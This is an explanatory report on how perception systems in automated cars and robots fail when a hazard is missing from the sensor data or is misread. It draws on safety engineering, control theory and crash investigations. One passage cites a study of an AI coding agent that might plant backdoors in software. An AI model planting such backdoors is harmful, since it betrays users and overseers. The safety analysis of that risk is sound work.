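# How perception systems fail when a hazard is missing from the input or the scene is misinterpreted

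## How a perception-based controller works and where the two failures enter

A perception-based controller is a machine that acts on a learned interpretation of sensor data. In an automated car, the most familiar example, a neural network trained on recorded driving turns camera images, radar echoes and laser returns into a list of road users and lane markings, and other software steers and brakes according to that list. Many warehouse robots and camera-guided drones work the same way. All of these machines act on an estimate of the world, which can leave out something they need to avoid.

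A perception system can fail to recognize a hazard in two ways. With missing input, the sensors deliver no data from which anyone could detect the hazard. With misinterpretation, the sensor data contains the hazard but the system reads it wrongly, often because none of its categories fit. Both failures can occur even when every part of the machine works and its designers wanted the right thing.

### The loop from street to brakes

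Suppose a car is 40 metres from a pedestrian crossing, travelling at 50 km/h (about 14 metres a second), and a woman is walking towards the crossing. The state of the world, $x$, consists of the positions and speeds of the car, the woman and everyone else nearby. The car's sensors convert part of that state into an observation, $y$, such as a grid of pixel values, a cloud of laser points or a few radar echoes. The observation also depends on conditions, $e$, such as light, fog and rain, so $y = s(x, e)$, where $s$ represents the sensors.

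A trained network $h$ takes the observation and returns an interpretation $z = h(y)$, which might amount to "pedestrian, 4 metres from the car's path, walking at 1.4 metres a second". Prediction software extends this a few seconds ahead. At that pace the woman will step into the car's path in 2.9 seconds, which is also when the car will get there. The planner compares the two forecasts and picks an action $u$, in this case braking at 4 metres per second squared, enough to stop the car in about 24 metres. Call prediction and planning together $g$, so that $u = g(z)$. The car slows, the woman crosses, and the street is in a new state, which the sensors sample again a fraction of a second later. With $f$ for the physics that carries one state into the next, the whole loop fits on a line:

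$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; g(h(s(x_t, e_t)))\big)$$

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses almost the same equation for a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it combines the sensors and the network into a single function. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to correct the output of perception whatever caused the error. However, a single function doesn't distinguish missing input from misinterpretation. In one of the paper's bad-weather scenes, the network fails to detect a nearby vehicle, and the combined function alone can't show whether the weather removed the vehicle from the image or the network missed a faint shape that was still there. This report keeps $s$ and $h$ separate because missing input arises in $s$ and misinterpretation in $h$.

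### What designers intend and what training scores

The designers' aim is about $x$: do not hit anyone. The training of $h$ never touches $x$. Engineers collect $N$ recorded observations, attach a label $z_i$ to each (where the pedestrians are, say), and adjust the network until its average penalty $\ell$ for disagreeing with the labels is small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(h(y_i),\, z_i\big)$$

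Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that sensor measurements are a stand-in for what engineers care about. The camera supplies pixels, while engineers think in terms of objects and situations. If something in the street leaves no trace in the recordings, the network cannot learn to respond to it. The labels usually come from a predefined list. If the list puts two kinds of road user under one heading, reporting them separately does not improve the network's score, even where a driver would treat them very differently.

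The usual formula also weights every recording equally. In a set of 10,000 images, each one contributes a ten-thousandth of the average, whether the person in it stands far back on the pavement or in the car's lane. Safety engineers instead multiply how often a situation occurs by how much harm it can do. Developers can bring training closer to that by weighting for severity or repeating dangerous scenes in the data, both of which Abrecht and colleagues mention. Neither measure helps with a danger that the sensors never recorded or that the labels do not distinguish, so a network can score very well and still be prone to both failures.

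### Telling missing input from misinterpretation

In a *missing input* failure, the observation carries no usable trace of the hazard, so no interpretation of it could reveal the danger. In a *misinterpretation* failure, the observation carries a trace, but the system reads it wrongly, mainly because it lacks a needed concept. A *concept* is any distinction the system can represent and act on, such as a kind of object, a state, a relation between objects, or an expected behaviour.

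A wrong reading matters only if it changes what the machine does. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar road sign requiring drivers to stop for another sign that also requires stopping. The car still stops, so no hazard follows.

We can tell the two failures apart by asking whether an ideal interpreter, given the same observation, would have acted safely. The ideal interpreter has everything the sensors have delivered up to that moment and complete general knowledge of how streets, people and sensors behave, but no other access to the scene. It is therefore weaker than the "perfect observer" that Miao and colleagues use as their benchmark, which takes its answer from the true state $x$ and so is never wrong, even in fog. The input was missing if the perfect observer would have kept the car safe but the ideal interpreter would not. If the ideal interpreter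 would have kept it safe, the real system misread the input it had.

An interpreter could avoid nearly every crash by never moving, so the test must exclude that strategy. Miao and colleagues likewise exclude "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution to their own problem. The ideal interpreter must make the journey, and it may slow down only for a reason it can find in the observation.

A warehouse robot's only sensor might be a laser that sweeps a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the floor. If a steel beam juts out from a shelf at chest height, the laser passes underneath, the scan matches that of a clear aisle, and the robot drives its mast into the beam. Even an ideal interpreter would have no more reason to stop in this aisle than in any other, because the scan contains no information about the beam. Further training on such scans would not supply that information.

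In a second version of the crossing example, it is clear daylight and the woman on foot is replaced by a woman riding an electric scooter at 20 km/h, 16 metres from the car's path. The system has no category for scooter riders, so it labels her a pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues expect this error from networks trained on the many datasets that contain no scooter riders. If the system bases its forecast of her speed on the category, it assumes walking pace. She would then need more than 11 seconds to reach the car's path, so the planner keeps going. At her real speed she gets there in 2.9 seconds, at the same time as the car. The images showed the scooter's wheels, her motionless legs and the distance she covered between frames. An ideal interpreter would have braked given those images, so this failure is misinterpretation.

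The third case is mixed. A delivery van stands just short of the crossing, and a child behind it is about to run out. The car's sensors register no part of the child, so no interpreter could report that a child is there. But the sensors do register the van, and it visibly hides a strip of pavement right beside the crossing. With an ideal interpreter, the car would have slowed enough to stop for anyone who might emerge. A system that treats the hidden pavement as empty misreads the input it has, even though input about the child is missing. Under the test, this is misinterpretation, since a safe action was available from the observation. Engineers could still address it with either a sensor that reaches behind the van or a concept of hidden space.

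Nobody can build the ideal interpreter, so investigators instead have people or better software examine the recording afterwards. If a reviewer finds the hazard in the data, a trace was there, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that there was no trace, because it may still exist in a form that people are bad at seeing, such as a weak pattern in the radar returns. Hindsight can lead to the opposite error, because a reviewer who knows that a pedestrian stood at a certain spot will make out a figure in a smudge that gave no sound reason to brake at the time.

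### The process model in systems safety

The distinction comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, whose accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem. In this model, an accident can happen without any part breaking, when a controller follows its specification in a situation where the specification is wrong.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out four conditions for controlling any process: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to ascertain its state. Missing input breaks the fourth condition, and misinterpretation breaks the third. Even perfect perception would not fix failures of the first two. A car whose objective rewards punctuality above all might drive at the woman on the crossing despite perceiving her correctly, and a car with faulty brakes might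 compute the right command but fail to carry it out.

In STAMP, the *process model* is the controller's internal picture of what it controls. The controller chooses commands based on this picture, so an unsafe command often traces back to a picture that does not match reality. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for the hazard analysis built on STAMP, lists how this mismatch arises. Feedback may be incorrect, arrive late, never arrive, or be absent from the design. The controller may also misinterpret or ignore correct feedback. One reason the handbook gives for ignoring correct feedback is that the controller lacks a process model with the necessary conditions to update, which is very close to lacking a concept.

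Leveson and Thomas's running example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which should engage after touchdown. On a wet runway the wheels can skim over the water and barely turn, so the computer may never receive the indication that the aircraft has landed. If it relies only on wheel speed and the weight on the wheels, and both look as they do in flight, the input is missing. In another scenario, the measured wheel speed drops to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working, and the computer registers a stationary aircraft and does not brake. Leveson and Thomas class this as correct feedback wrongly interpreted, but a page later they cite zero speed from locked wheels as a case of a sensor that cannot provide the necessary feedback. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on how much history counts as part of the observation. A computer with the last second of readings would keep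 braking, because a wheel that was turning at landing speed an instant ago cannot belong to a parked aircraft, but a computer with only the latest reading could not tell whether the aircraft had stopped.

The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999, raises the same difficulty. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent, the touchdown sensors sent a momentary signal, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. *Engineering a Safer World* describes this as software misinterpreting sensor noise. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides unsafe commands by whether the input correctly showed the situation (Class 1) or did not adequately show it (Class 2), and he applies both classes to the lander. His Class 2 remedies include using the radar altimeter as a second source and filtering out very short touchdown signals. The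 filter can only work if a passing vibration produces a different signal from lasting contact with the ground, in which case the input already contained the information needed to tell them apart. Thomas's Class 1 is also broader than misinterpretation, since it includes flawed decision rules and badly assigned responsibilities.

Researchers have begun to apply this framework to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as the understanding of the process that it acquired in training. The paper's own analysis, however, treats people as the controllers and the AI as part of the controlled process. The faulty process model is then a person's. For example, an operator may assume that the system is still operating in conditions like those of its training after the conditions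 have changed. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied the method to an AI coding agent that might plant backdoors in software.

An automated car uses the trained network as the controller, an arrangement that Barrett and colleagues leave out of scope. This makes the process model much harder to inspect. For an aircraft brake, engineers can list the model's few variables, such as airborne or landed and moving or stopped, and check what is missing. A neural network spreads its distinctions over millions of numerical weights. Engineers can read some of these distinctions from the network's output labels, but they have to run experiments to find the rest.

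## Why a controller cannot respond to a hazard its input does not show

The warehouse robot that drives its mast into a steel beam receives the same laser scan as it would in a clear aisle. This is *aliasing*, in which two states of the world call for different actions but produce the same observation. Aliasing limits every controller, regardless of the size of its network or the amount of training data, because a controller can act only on its observations.

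### One scan, two aisles

Call the clear aisle $x^A$ and the blocked aisle $x^B$, and write $y_{0:t}$ for everything the sensors have delivered up to time $t$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that turns this history into an action, or into a probability for each action. If the two aisles produce the same history, the policy gives the same result in both:

$$y^A_{0:t} = y^B_{0:t} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(u \mid y^A_{0:t}) = \pi(u \mid y^B_{0:t}) \quad \text{for every action } u$$

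A robot therefore either stops in both aisles or drives down both and hits the beam. Choosing at random doesn't help. A policy that stops with probability $q$ makes a needless stop in the clear aisle with probability $q$ and hits the beam with probability $1-q$, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Waiting doesn't help either, because the robot acts the same way in both aisles and so gets the same next scan in both, until a scan differs or the mast hits the beam.

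The same reasoning applies to the planner. If the network $h$ maps two different images to the same interpretation, the planner can't distinguish the scenes, even though the camera recorded the difference. Retraining $h$ can fix this, but it can't recover a difference that the camera didn't record.

### What the missing information costs

Designers can at least choose the cheaper error. Suppose that, given everything a car has observed, a hazard lies ahead with probability $p$. Braking costs $c$ and avoids any collision, and a collision costs $C$. Braking every time loses $c$, driving on loses $p \times C$ on average, and any random mixture falls in between. The lowest achievable loss is

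$$L^* = \min(c,\; p \times C)$$

A car with full information would brake only for real hazards and lose $p \times c$.

Suppose a hazard is present on a given passage with probability $p = 0.0005$, braking carries a loss of $c = 1$, and hitting a hazard carries a loss of $C = 1000$. For a car that cannot see the hazard, driving on has an expected loss of 0.5 per passage and braking has a loss of 1, so driving on is optimal. Over a million passages, the car meets about 500 hazards and hits all of them, for a total loss of about 500,000. Braking every time would bring the total to 1,000,000. A car that could see the hazards would brake only for them, for a total loss of about 500.

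More data makes the estimate of $p$ more accurate. The car should brake when $p$ exceeds $c/C = 0.001$. In 10,000 recorded passages, engineers would expect about five hazards, and an unlucky sample with eleven would lead them to make the car always brake. A million passages would give roughly 500 hazards, give or take a few dozen, which leaves no real doubt that driving on has the lower expected loss. But the expected loss then settles at 0.5, a thousand times that of the fully informed car.

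A collision could arguably count for far more than a thousand needless stops. If $C$ is 1,000,000, driving on loses 500 per passage, so the car should always brake. It then avoids the 500 collisions and makes about 999,500 needless stops. If $C$ is 1000, an intermediate action can do better than either braking or driving on. For example, if slowing down adds a loss of 0.2 but reduces the loss from a collision to 100, the expected loss falls to $0.2 + 0.0005 \times 100 = 0.25$. The car still slows on every empty street, and its loss is still 500 times that of a fully informed controller. A new sensor that detected half the hazards without false alarms would also reduce the loss to about 0.25, and the car would not have to slow on empty streets.

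Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general bound. They were partly prompted by the debate over whether cameras alone are enough for automated cars, though they work out their bounds for simpler tasks, such as catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. They score each task from 0 to 1 and let $R^{\perp}$ be the best expected score a robot could get while ignoring its sensor. If $I$ is the mutual information between observation and state (a measure of how much one reveals about the other), then for a single decision the best score $R^*$ satisfies

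$$R^* \;\le\; \sup\{\, r \in [0,1] : D(r \,\|\, R^{\perp}) \le I \,\}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $r$ and $R^{\perp}$. This is the most familiar version of the bound, and the paper also gives a more general form and an extension to many steps.

Suppose a drone must swerve left or right around an obstacle that is equally likely to block either side. Guessing succeeds half the time, so $R^{\perp} = 0.5$. If the sensor supplies 0.1 nats of information (about a seventh of a bit), the bound is about 0.72, so no network, training method or amount of computing can get the drone past the obstacle more than about 72% of the time. When $I = 0$, the bound equals $R^{\perp}$, and the drone can do no better than it would without a sensor. The bound can be loose in other tasks, so Majumdar and colleagues compare it with the scores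 of actual controllers to measure the gap.

### What memory recovers

The aliasing argument applies to whole input histories, so earlier input may still distinguish two scenes that look identical now. Suppose a cyclist rides behind a parked lorry. Two seconds later the camera shows only the lorry, as it would if nobody were there. A controller that uses only the current image has to treat both cases alike, but one with memory can infer that the cyclist is probably about to emerge. If one cyclist in five stops or turns off behind the lorry, $p$ is 0.8, and braking is clearly right.

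The standard mathematical framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for solving it from operations research into AI. A POMDP specifies how actions change the state, how states produce observations, and what each outcome is worth. The controller keeps a *belief state* $b$, a probability for every possible state of the world, and updates it after each action and observation:

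$$b_{t+1}(x') \;\propto\; P(y_{t+1} \mid x') \sum_{x} P(x' \mid x, u_t)\, b_t(x)$$

The sum applies the physics to the old belief, so the imagined cyclist keeps moving behind the lorry. The factor in front then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation. The belief state summarises everything in the history that matters for the decision. Boutilier and Poole note in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* that it allows optimal policies without explicit reference to the past, but requires a lot of computation. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller consider an exact belief state intractable for large problems and use an approximation.

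Learned controllers often take in several past observations at once, which can let them infer quantities that no single observation shows. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes *Rapid Motor Adaptation*, which trains a robot to infer hidden physical parameters from its recent observations. This works because a parameter such as ground friction affects how the robot moves, and therefore affects those observations.

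Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, measured the effect of memory in a simple highway simulator. At every step, each nearby vehicle had a 25% chance of vanishing from the car's input. The car's average score was 108.7 with only the current observation, 118.3 with two observations and 126.6 with three, but 121.9 with five. These appear to be single training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. The simulation also favours memory because each disappearance is independent, which gives a vehicle only a 1.6% chance of being hidden for three steps in a row. A real van can hide a child during the car's whole approach. The car's observation history is then the same whether or not the child is there, so the belief state can only contain the general rate at which children run out from behind vans.

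A controller also may not detect that something is missing. Haklidir trained the car with help from a teacher that received the full state, and made the teacher's influence depend on how uncertain the car was. Haklidir measured this uncertainty by how much five small networks differed in their predictions of the next observation. A hidden vehicle appears as a row of zeros in both the input and the target, so the five predictions for it can be identical. Haklidir calls this *observability blindness*. With half the vehicles hidden at any moment, the teacher's influence fell almost to its minimum after about 2,800 of 50,000 training steps. However, it fell even sooner when fewer vehicles were hidden, so the fall by itself is weak evidence for this explanation. The presence of the same zeros in the input and the target is stronger evidence.

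Haklidir proposes training the five networks to predict the full state instead, but did not test this. It may not be enough, because networks that minimise squared error on plentiful data should all converge on the same average position for the hidden vehicle, so their predictions would agree again. The networks would have to predict a range of possible positions to represent the uncertainty about where the vehicle is.

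### Learning where the blind spots are

An agent that can't tell dangerous states from safe ones might still learn where it confuses them and ask for help there. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues tested this idea in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their example, a car is trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles, and its representation has no feature for an ambulance. When the car meets one on a real road, it keeps driving where it should pull over, and further training in the same simulator can't correct this.

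Many real states $s_{real}$ map to one simulator state $s_{sim}$. The agent's policy $\pi_{sim}$ works well in the simulator. An overseer, which the paper calls an oracle, sees the real state and judges whether the agent's action is acceptable. A simulator state is a *blind spot* if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map to it. This definition covers both failures, including cases where a camera recorded the ambulance but the information was lost between sensor and planner.

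Under this definition, one "unacceptable" verdict from the overseer proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" verdicts can rule that out. If a hazard is present in one of every 2,000 real states that correspond to a simulator state, 1,000 randomly chosen checks will miss it about 61% of the time. Demonstrations add another uncertainty, because an expert who acts differently from the agent may have picked another good action.

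Ramakrishnan and colleagues handle these errors with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method for combining unreliable labels. It starts with the average verdict for each state, estimates how often each kind of verdict is wrong, revises the labels, and repeats the last two steps until the labels settle. A classifier trained on these labels then predicts blind spots in states the overseer never checked. Because blind spots are rare, the researchers repeat examples of them in the training data, then adjust the classifier's threshold to match the true rate. When the classifier flags a state, the agent asks the overseer what to do.

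The experiments used two small video games. In Catcher, a paddle catches falling fruit, but in the "real" version some fruit on the right-hand side is bad and the agent can't tell which. In FlappyBird, a bird flies between pipes, some of which are copper and dangerous to approach from high up, but the agent can't tell which are copper. When the overseer strictly judged randomly chosen states in Catcher, the classifier found nearly all the blind spots, with an F1 score of 0.99 on states it had not seen before. The F1 score accounts for both missed blind spots and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. It fell to 0.46 when a strict overseer watched the agent play and corrected it, which is closer to how people would give feedback.

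The FlappyBird results show how much the agent gained by asking. Here the overseer was lenient and objected only to seriously bad actions:

| How the agent learned when to ask | Average reward | How often it asked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, treating each difference as a possible error | −186 | 23% |
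| Corrections during the agent's own play | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. Reviewed demonstrations left the agent worse off than never asking. The expert flew low near copper pipes from the start, so the data did not cover the dangerous positions the agent would reach on its own. The review also classified the agent's early deviations as safe, and the agent then flew high without asking.

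The overseer in these experiments was another program with full access to the game. A human who saw only the agent's sensor data could not have done the same job. The method also relies on blind spots correlating with features the agent can observe, as bad fruit does with the right-hand side of the screen. The agent can learn to ask for help on that side, but it still can't tell good fruit from bad.

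An observer who finds an error also needs to know its cause, because a missing feature calls for a new sensor or a better representation, while a careless error calls for more practice. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for inferring from an actor's behaviour which features the actor can't perceive and how often it errs for other reasons. One test used an agent that was supposed to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. After 100 observed actions, the method gave 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour alone was missing. It overestimated the agent's random error rate as 40%, when the true rate was 10%. But a version that assumed almost no random error did worse, because it attributed random errors to additional blind spots.

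In the other test, people cooked from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were errors, and the salt and sugar accounted for only 7 of those 24 percentage points. The method identified exactly the right pair of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. The observer knew every relevant feature of the task and the correct action in each state, an advantage that is rare in practice.

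### Imitating an expert who sees more

Many controllers learn by copying an expert, a method called *imitation learning* or, in its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*. The expert may be a human driver with a better view than the camera, or a program that reads the true state of a simulator. The expert's actions then depend on information that the learner lacks. For a given observation, the learner can at best reproduce the expert's average behaviour over all the states that might lie behind it:

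$$\pi_{clone}(u \mid y) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid y)\, \pi_{expert}(u \mid x)$$

A learner that copies the expert can do much worse than the best policy available to it. With the same losses as before, but a hidden hazard present 1% of the time, a driver who can't see the hazard should always brake, because braking loses 1 and driving on loses 10 on average. An expert who can see the hazard brakes only when it is present, on 1% of passages. The clone copies this rate but can't see the hazard, so it brakes at random and loses about 9.9 on average.

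Researchers call this loss the *imitation gap*. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reduced it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by giving the expert less information. The original expert responded to road users that the learner's cameras could not show. The new expert ignores anyone outside the camera view. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and brakes for nearby hazards without relying on their exact speed. The expert's own driving score stayed the same, but the same network's score on routes of about two kilometres rose from 22.5 to 34.1 when it was trained on the new expert's demonstrations. On routes of about 150 metres, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Each result is an average over three trained networks. *LEAD* changed the expert's view and its caution together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

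*Racing the Clock* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that search buildings for objects, and compares a teacher that knows where the object is with one that has to search room by room. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives a robot arm's controller its observation history and a run of the task simulated beforehand from the full initial scene. That run supplies information that the sensors may not provide once the arm starts moving.

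### Causal confusion

A controller trained by imitation can also fail when its input shows the hazard. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network trained on driving video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered during training, it learns to brake for pedestrians instead.

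A rough calculation shows why training doesn't expose the error. Suppose a driver brakes once for two seconds in a one-minute video at ten frames a second, and the brake light turns on and off one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver on 598 of 600 frames, missing only the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends. But a car that follows the rule never brakes, because its light comes on only after braking has started.

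The error is treating an effect as a cause. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses this in causal inference notation, where $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable by hand. In the recordings, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. If someone switched on the light by hand, the driver would ignore it, so $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is the ordinary rate of braking.

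The brake light is an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues measured the effect in simpler tasks. They added the expert's previous action to the input in two control problems and three Atari games. The networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but then needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. For driving, they cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared networks with and without a record of the car's own recent path:

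| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The spreads for interventions and collisions are wide and overlap, but de Haan and colleagues also cite earlier driving studies in which imitators performed worse when given history.

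Different training methods can explain the apparent conflict with the case for memory. Haklidir's car was trained with a reward that penalised collisions, so copying its last action brought no reward in itself. A pure imitator is scored on how closely it matches the expert, and it can score well by copying the expert's last action, which is usually an excellent guess at the next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

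As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert about selected situations. In the two control problems, letting the network act identified the true causes after tens of trial runs. Recordings alone were not enough in the case they checked, because the past almost fully determined both the true causes and the misleading inputs. The method also needs inputs that represent causes and distractions separately, which camera pixels do not do, and they had not yet tried it on realistic driving.

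Causal confusion is a misinterpretation as long as the pedestrian is in the image, because an ideal interpreter would brake. It is harder to fix if, for example, dirt on the lens hides her from the camera while the human driver still sees her. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models such a hazard as a *hidden confounder*, here an unrecorded common cause of the driver's braking and the dashboard light. Covering the dashboard would stop the network from copying the light, but the pedestrian would still be missing from the remaining inputs.

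## How hazards drop out of sensor data, and how to act on what is not seen

A pedestrian can be missing from a car's input for several reasons. She may be behind another object, too far away, or too close to the bodywork for any sensor to detect. Glare, fog or a dirty lens can hide her from the camera, and software can discard a good measurement because it looks like clutter. In each case the car is left with much the same data as it would have on an empty road (aliasing), but the remedies differ.

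### What each sensor loses

Cameras and lidar (laser scanners) sense along straight lines, so opaque objects hide whatever is behind them. Suppose a camera will pass 1.5 metres from the side of a parked van, and a child is standing one metre past the van's far end, 2 metres from the camera's path. The child comes into view only when the camera is 3 metres from the van's far end. At 50 km/h, the camera draws level with the child 0.3 seconds later.

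A hazard's trace in sensor data weakens gradually with distance. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree, so a person half a metre wide spans about nine pixels at 100 metres and four or five at 200. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart places its points 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so each horizontal sweep puts one or two points on that person. There is no exact distance at which a faint trace becomes missing input, but at some point even an ideal interpreter could not tell the person from a post.

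Glare can erase a hazard from a camera image because every pixel has a maximum reading, which is 4,095 in a 12-bit camera. If scattered sunlight pushes both a pedestrian and the road behind her past that limit, both are recorded as 4,095 and no software can restore the difference. Weaker glare reduces contrast by adding the same amount of light to both. If the road reads 1,000 and her coat 800, the coat is 20% darker. With 3,000 added to each, the coat is only 5% darker, and a network may miss the difference even though it is still in the data.

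Fog and dust scatter light, and contrast falls exponentially with distance $d$:

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast at close range and $\beta$ measures the density of the fog. In fog where contrast drops to 5% at 60 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.05 per metre, and a dark car 30 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. A lidar pulse has to travel to the same car and back, so only about 5% of its light survives, and nearby droplets return echoes of their own. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so most of their energy passes through.

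A car's body hides the space next to it from the sensors on its roof. Suppose a lidar sits 2 metres above the ground in the middle of the roof, and the roof's edge is 1 metre to the side and 1.5 metres above the ground. The lowest beam that clears the edge reaches the ground 4 metres from the centre, so the lidar may miss a person lying in the 3-metre-wide strip beside the car. Short-range sensors on the doors and bumpers can cover most of that strip, but they rarely cover the space under the car. In 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco ended up under a Cruise robotaxi.

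### Radar echoes that software discards

A radar measures the distance to an object and, from the change in the echo's frequency, how fast the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 m/s closes at 20 m/s on a stopped lorry and on every bridge, road sign and manhole cover straight ahead. For an object at angle $\theta$ from the direction of travel, the software subtracts the measured closing speed from $v\cos\theta$, where $v$ is the car's own speed. A result near zero means the object is probably standing still.

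Many older automotive radars measure height poorly. A beam 5 degrees tall covers almost 9 metres of height at 100 metres, so a stopped lorry and a sign gantry above the road can produce very similar echoes. A car that braked for every gantry would endanger the traffic behind it, so some designers ignore stationary echoes, or give them little weight unless the radar has already tracked the same object in motion. Such a filter keeps a car that brakes to a halt in view of the radar on the list of obstacles, but may leave out one that was parked all along.

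In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described a crash with this pattern in Culver City, California. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on was following another vehicle. The vehicle ahead changed lanes, and the Tesla accelerated and hit a parked fire engine at about 31 mph. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, and to a design that let him disengage from driving. That finding does not establish that a filter removed the fire engine, but Tesla warned in the car's manual that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, particularly when a vehicle ahead moved out of the way.

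Whether a discarded radar echo counts as missing input depends on where we say the observation begins. If the filter runs inside the radar unit, the car's main computer never receives the echo, and retraining the computer's network won't help. If the raw echoes do reach the computer, an ideal interpreter could compare them with the camera image and tell the lorry from the gantry.

### Stopping within detection range

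A sensor that detects a hazard too late may be little better than one that never detects it. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d_{stop} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before braking and 33 metres while braking, a total of about 43 metres.

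Suppose fog cuts the detection range to 30 metres. The delay uses up 10 metres, and after 20 metres of braking the car hits a stationary obstacle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 20}$, or about 12.6 m/s. To find the highest speed from which it could stop in time, set $d_{stop}$ equal to the detection range $d$ and solve for $v$:

$$v_{safe} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

For 30 metres, this gives a safe speed of about 16 m/s (58 km/h). On a dry road, slowing by 4 m/s lets the vehicle stop instead of colliding at 46 km/h. If a wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s², the safe speed falls to 13.6 m/s.

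The delay is much longer when the system only warns a driver, who then has to notice the warning, understand it and brake. The table compares automatic braking with a driver who relies on the warning and takes 2.5 seconds:

| Detection range | Safe speed, automatic braking (0.5 s) | Safe speed, driver brakes after a warning (2.5 s) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 m | 8.4 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| 20 m | 12.8 m/s | 6.6 m/s |
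| 30 m | 16.2 m/s | 9.2 m/s |
| 50 m | 21.7 m/s | 13.7 m/s |
| 100 m | 31.8 m/s | 22.7 m/s |

At 20 m/s, this driver travels 50 metres before touching the brakes. If the system warns the driver only when it detects an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the warning comes too late for the driver to brake. The warning has to come when the car enters the fog, before the system can detect an obstacle.

### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

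Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver who is ready to take over. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced *degradation detection*, a monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes and feds want answers* (2024).

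NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes by March 2026, with one death and one injury. In the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In each of the additional crashes they learned of from Tesla's answers, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

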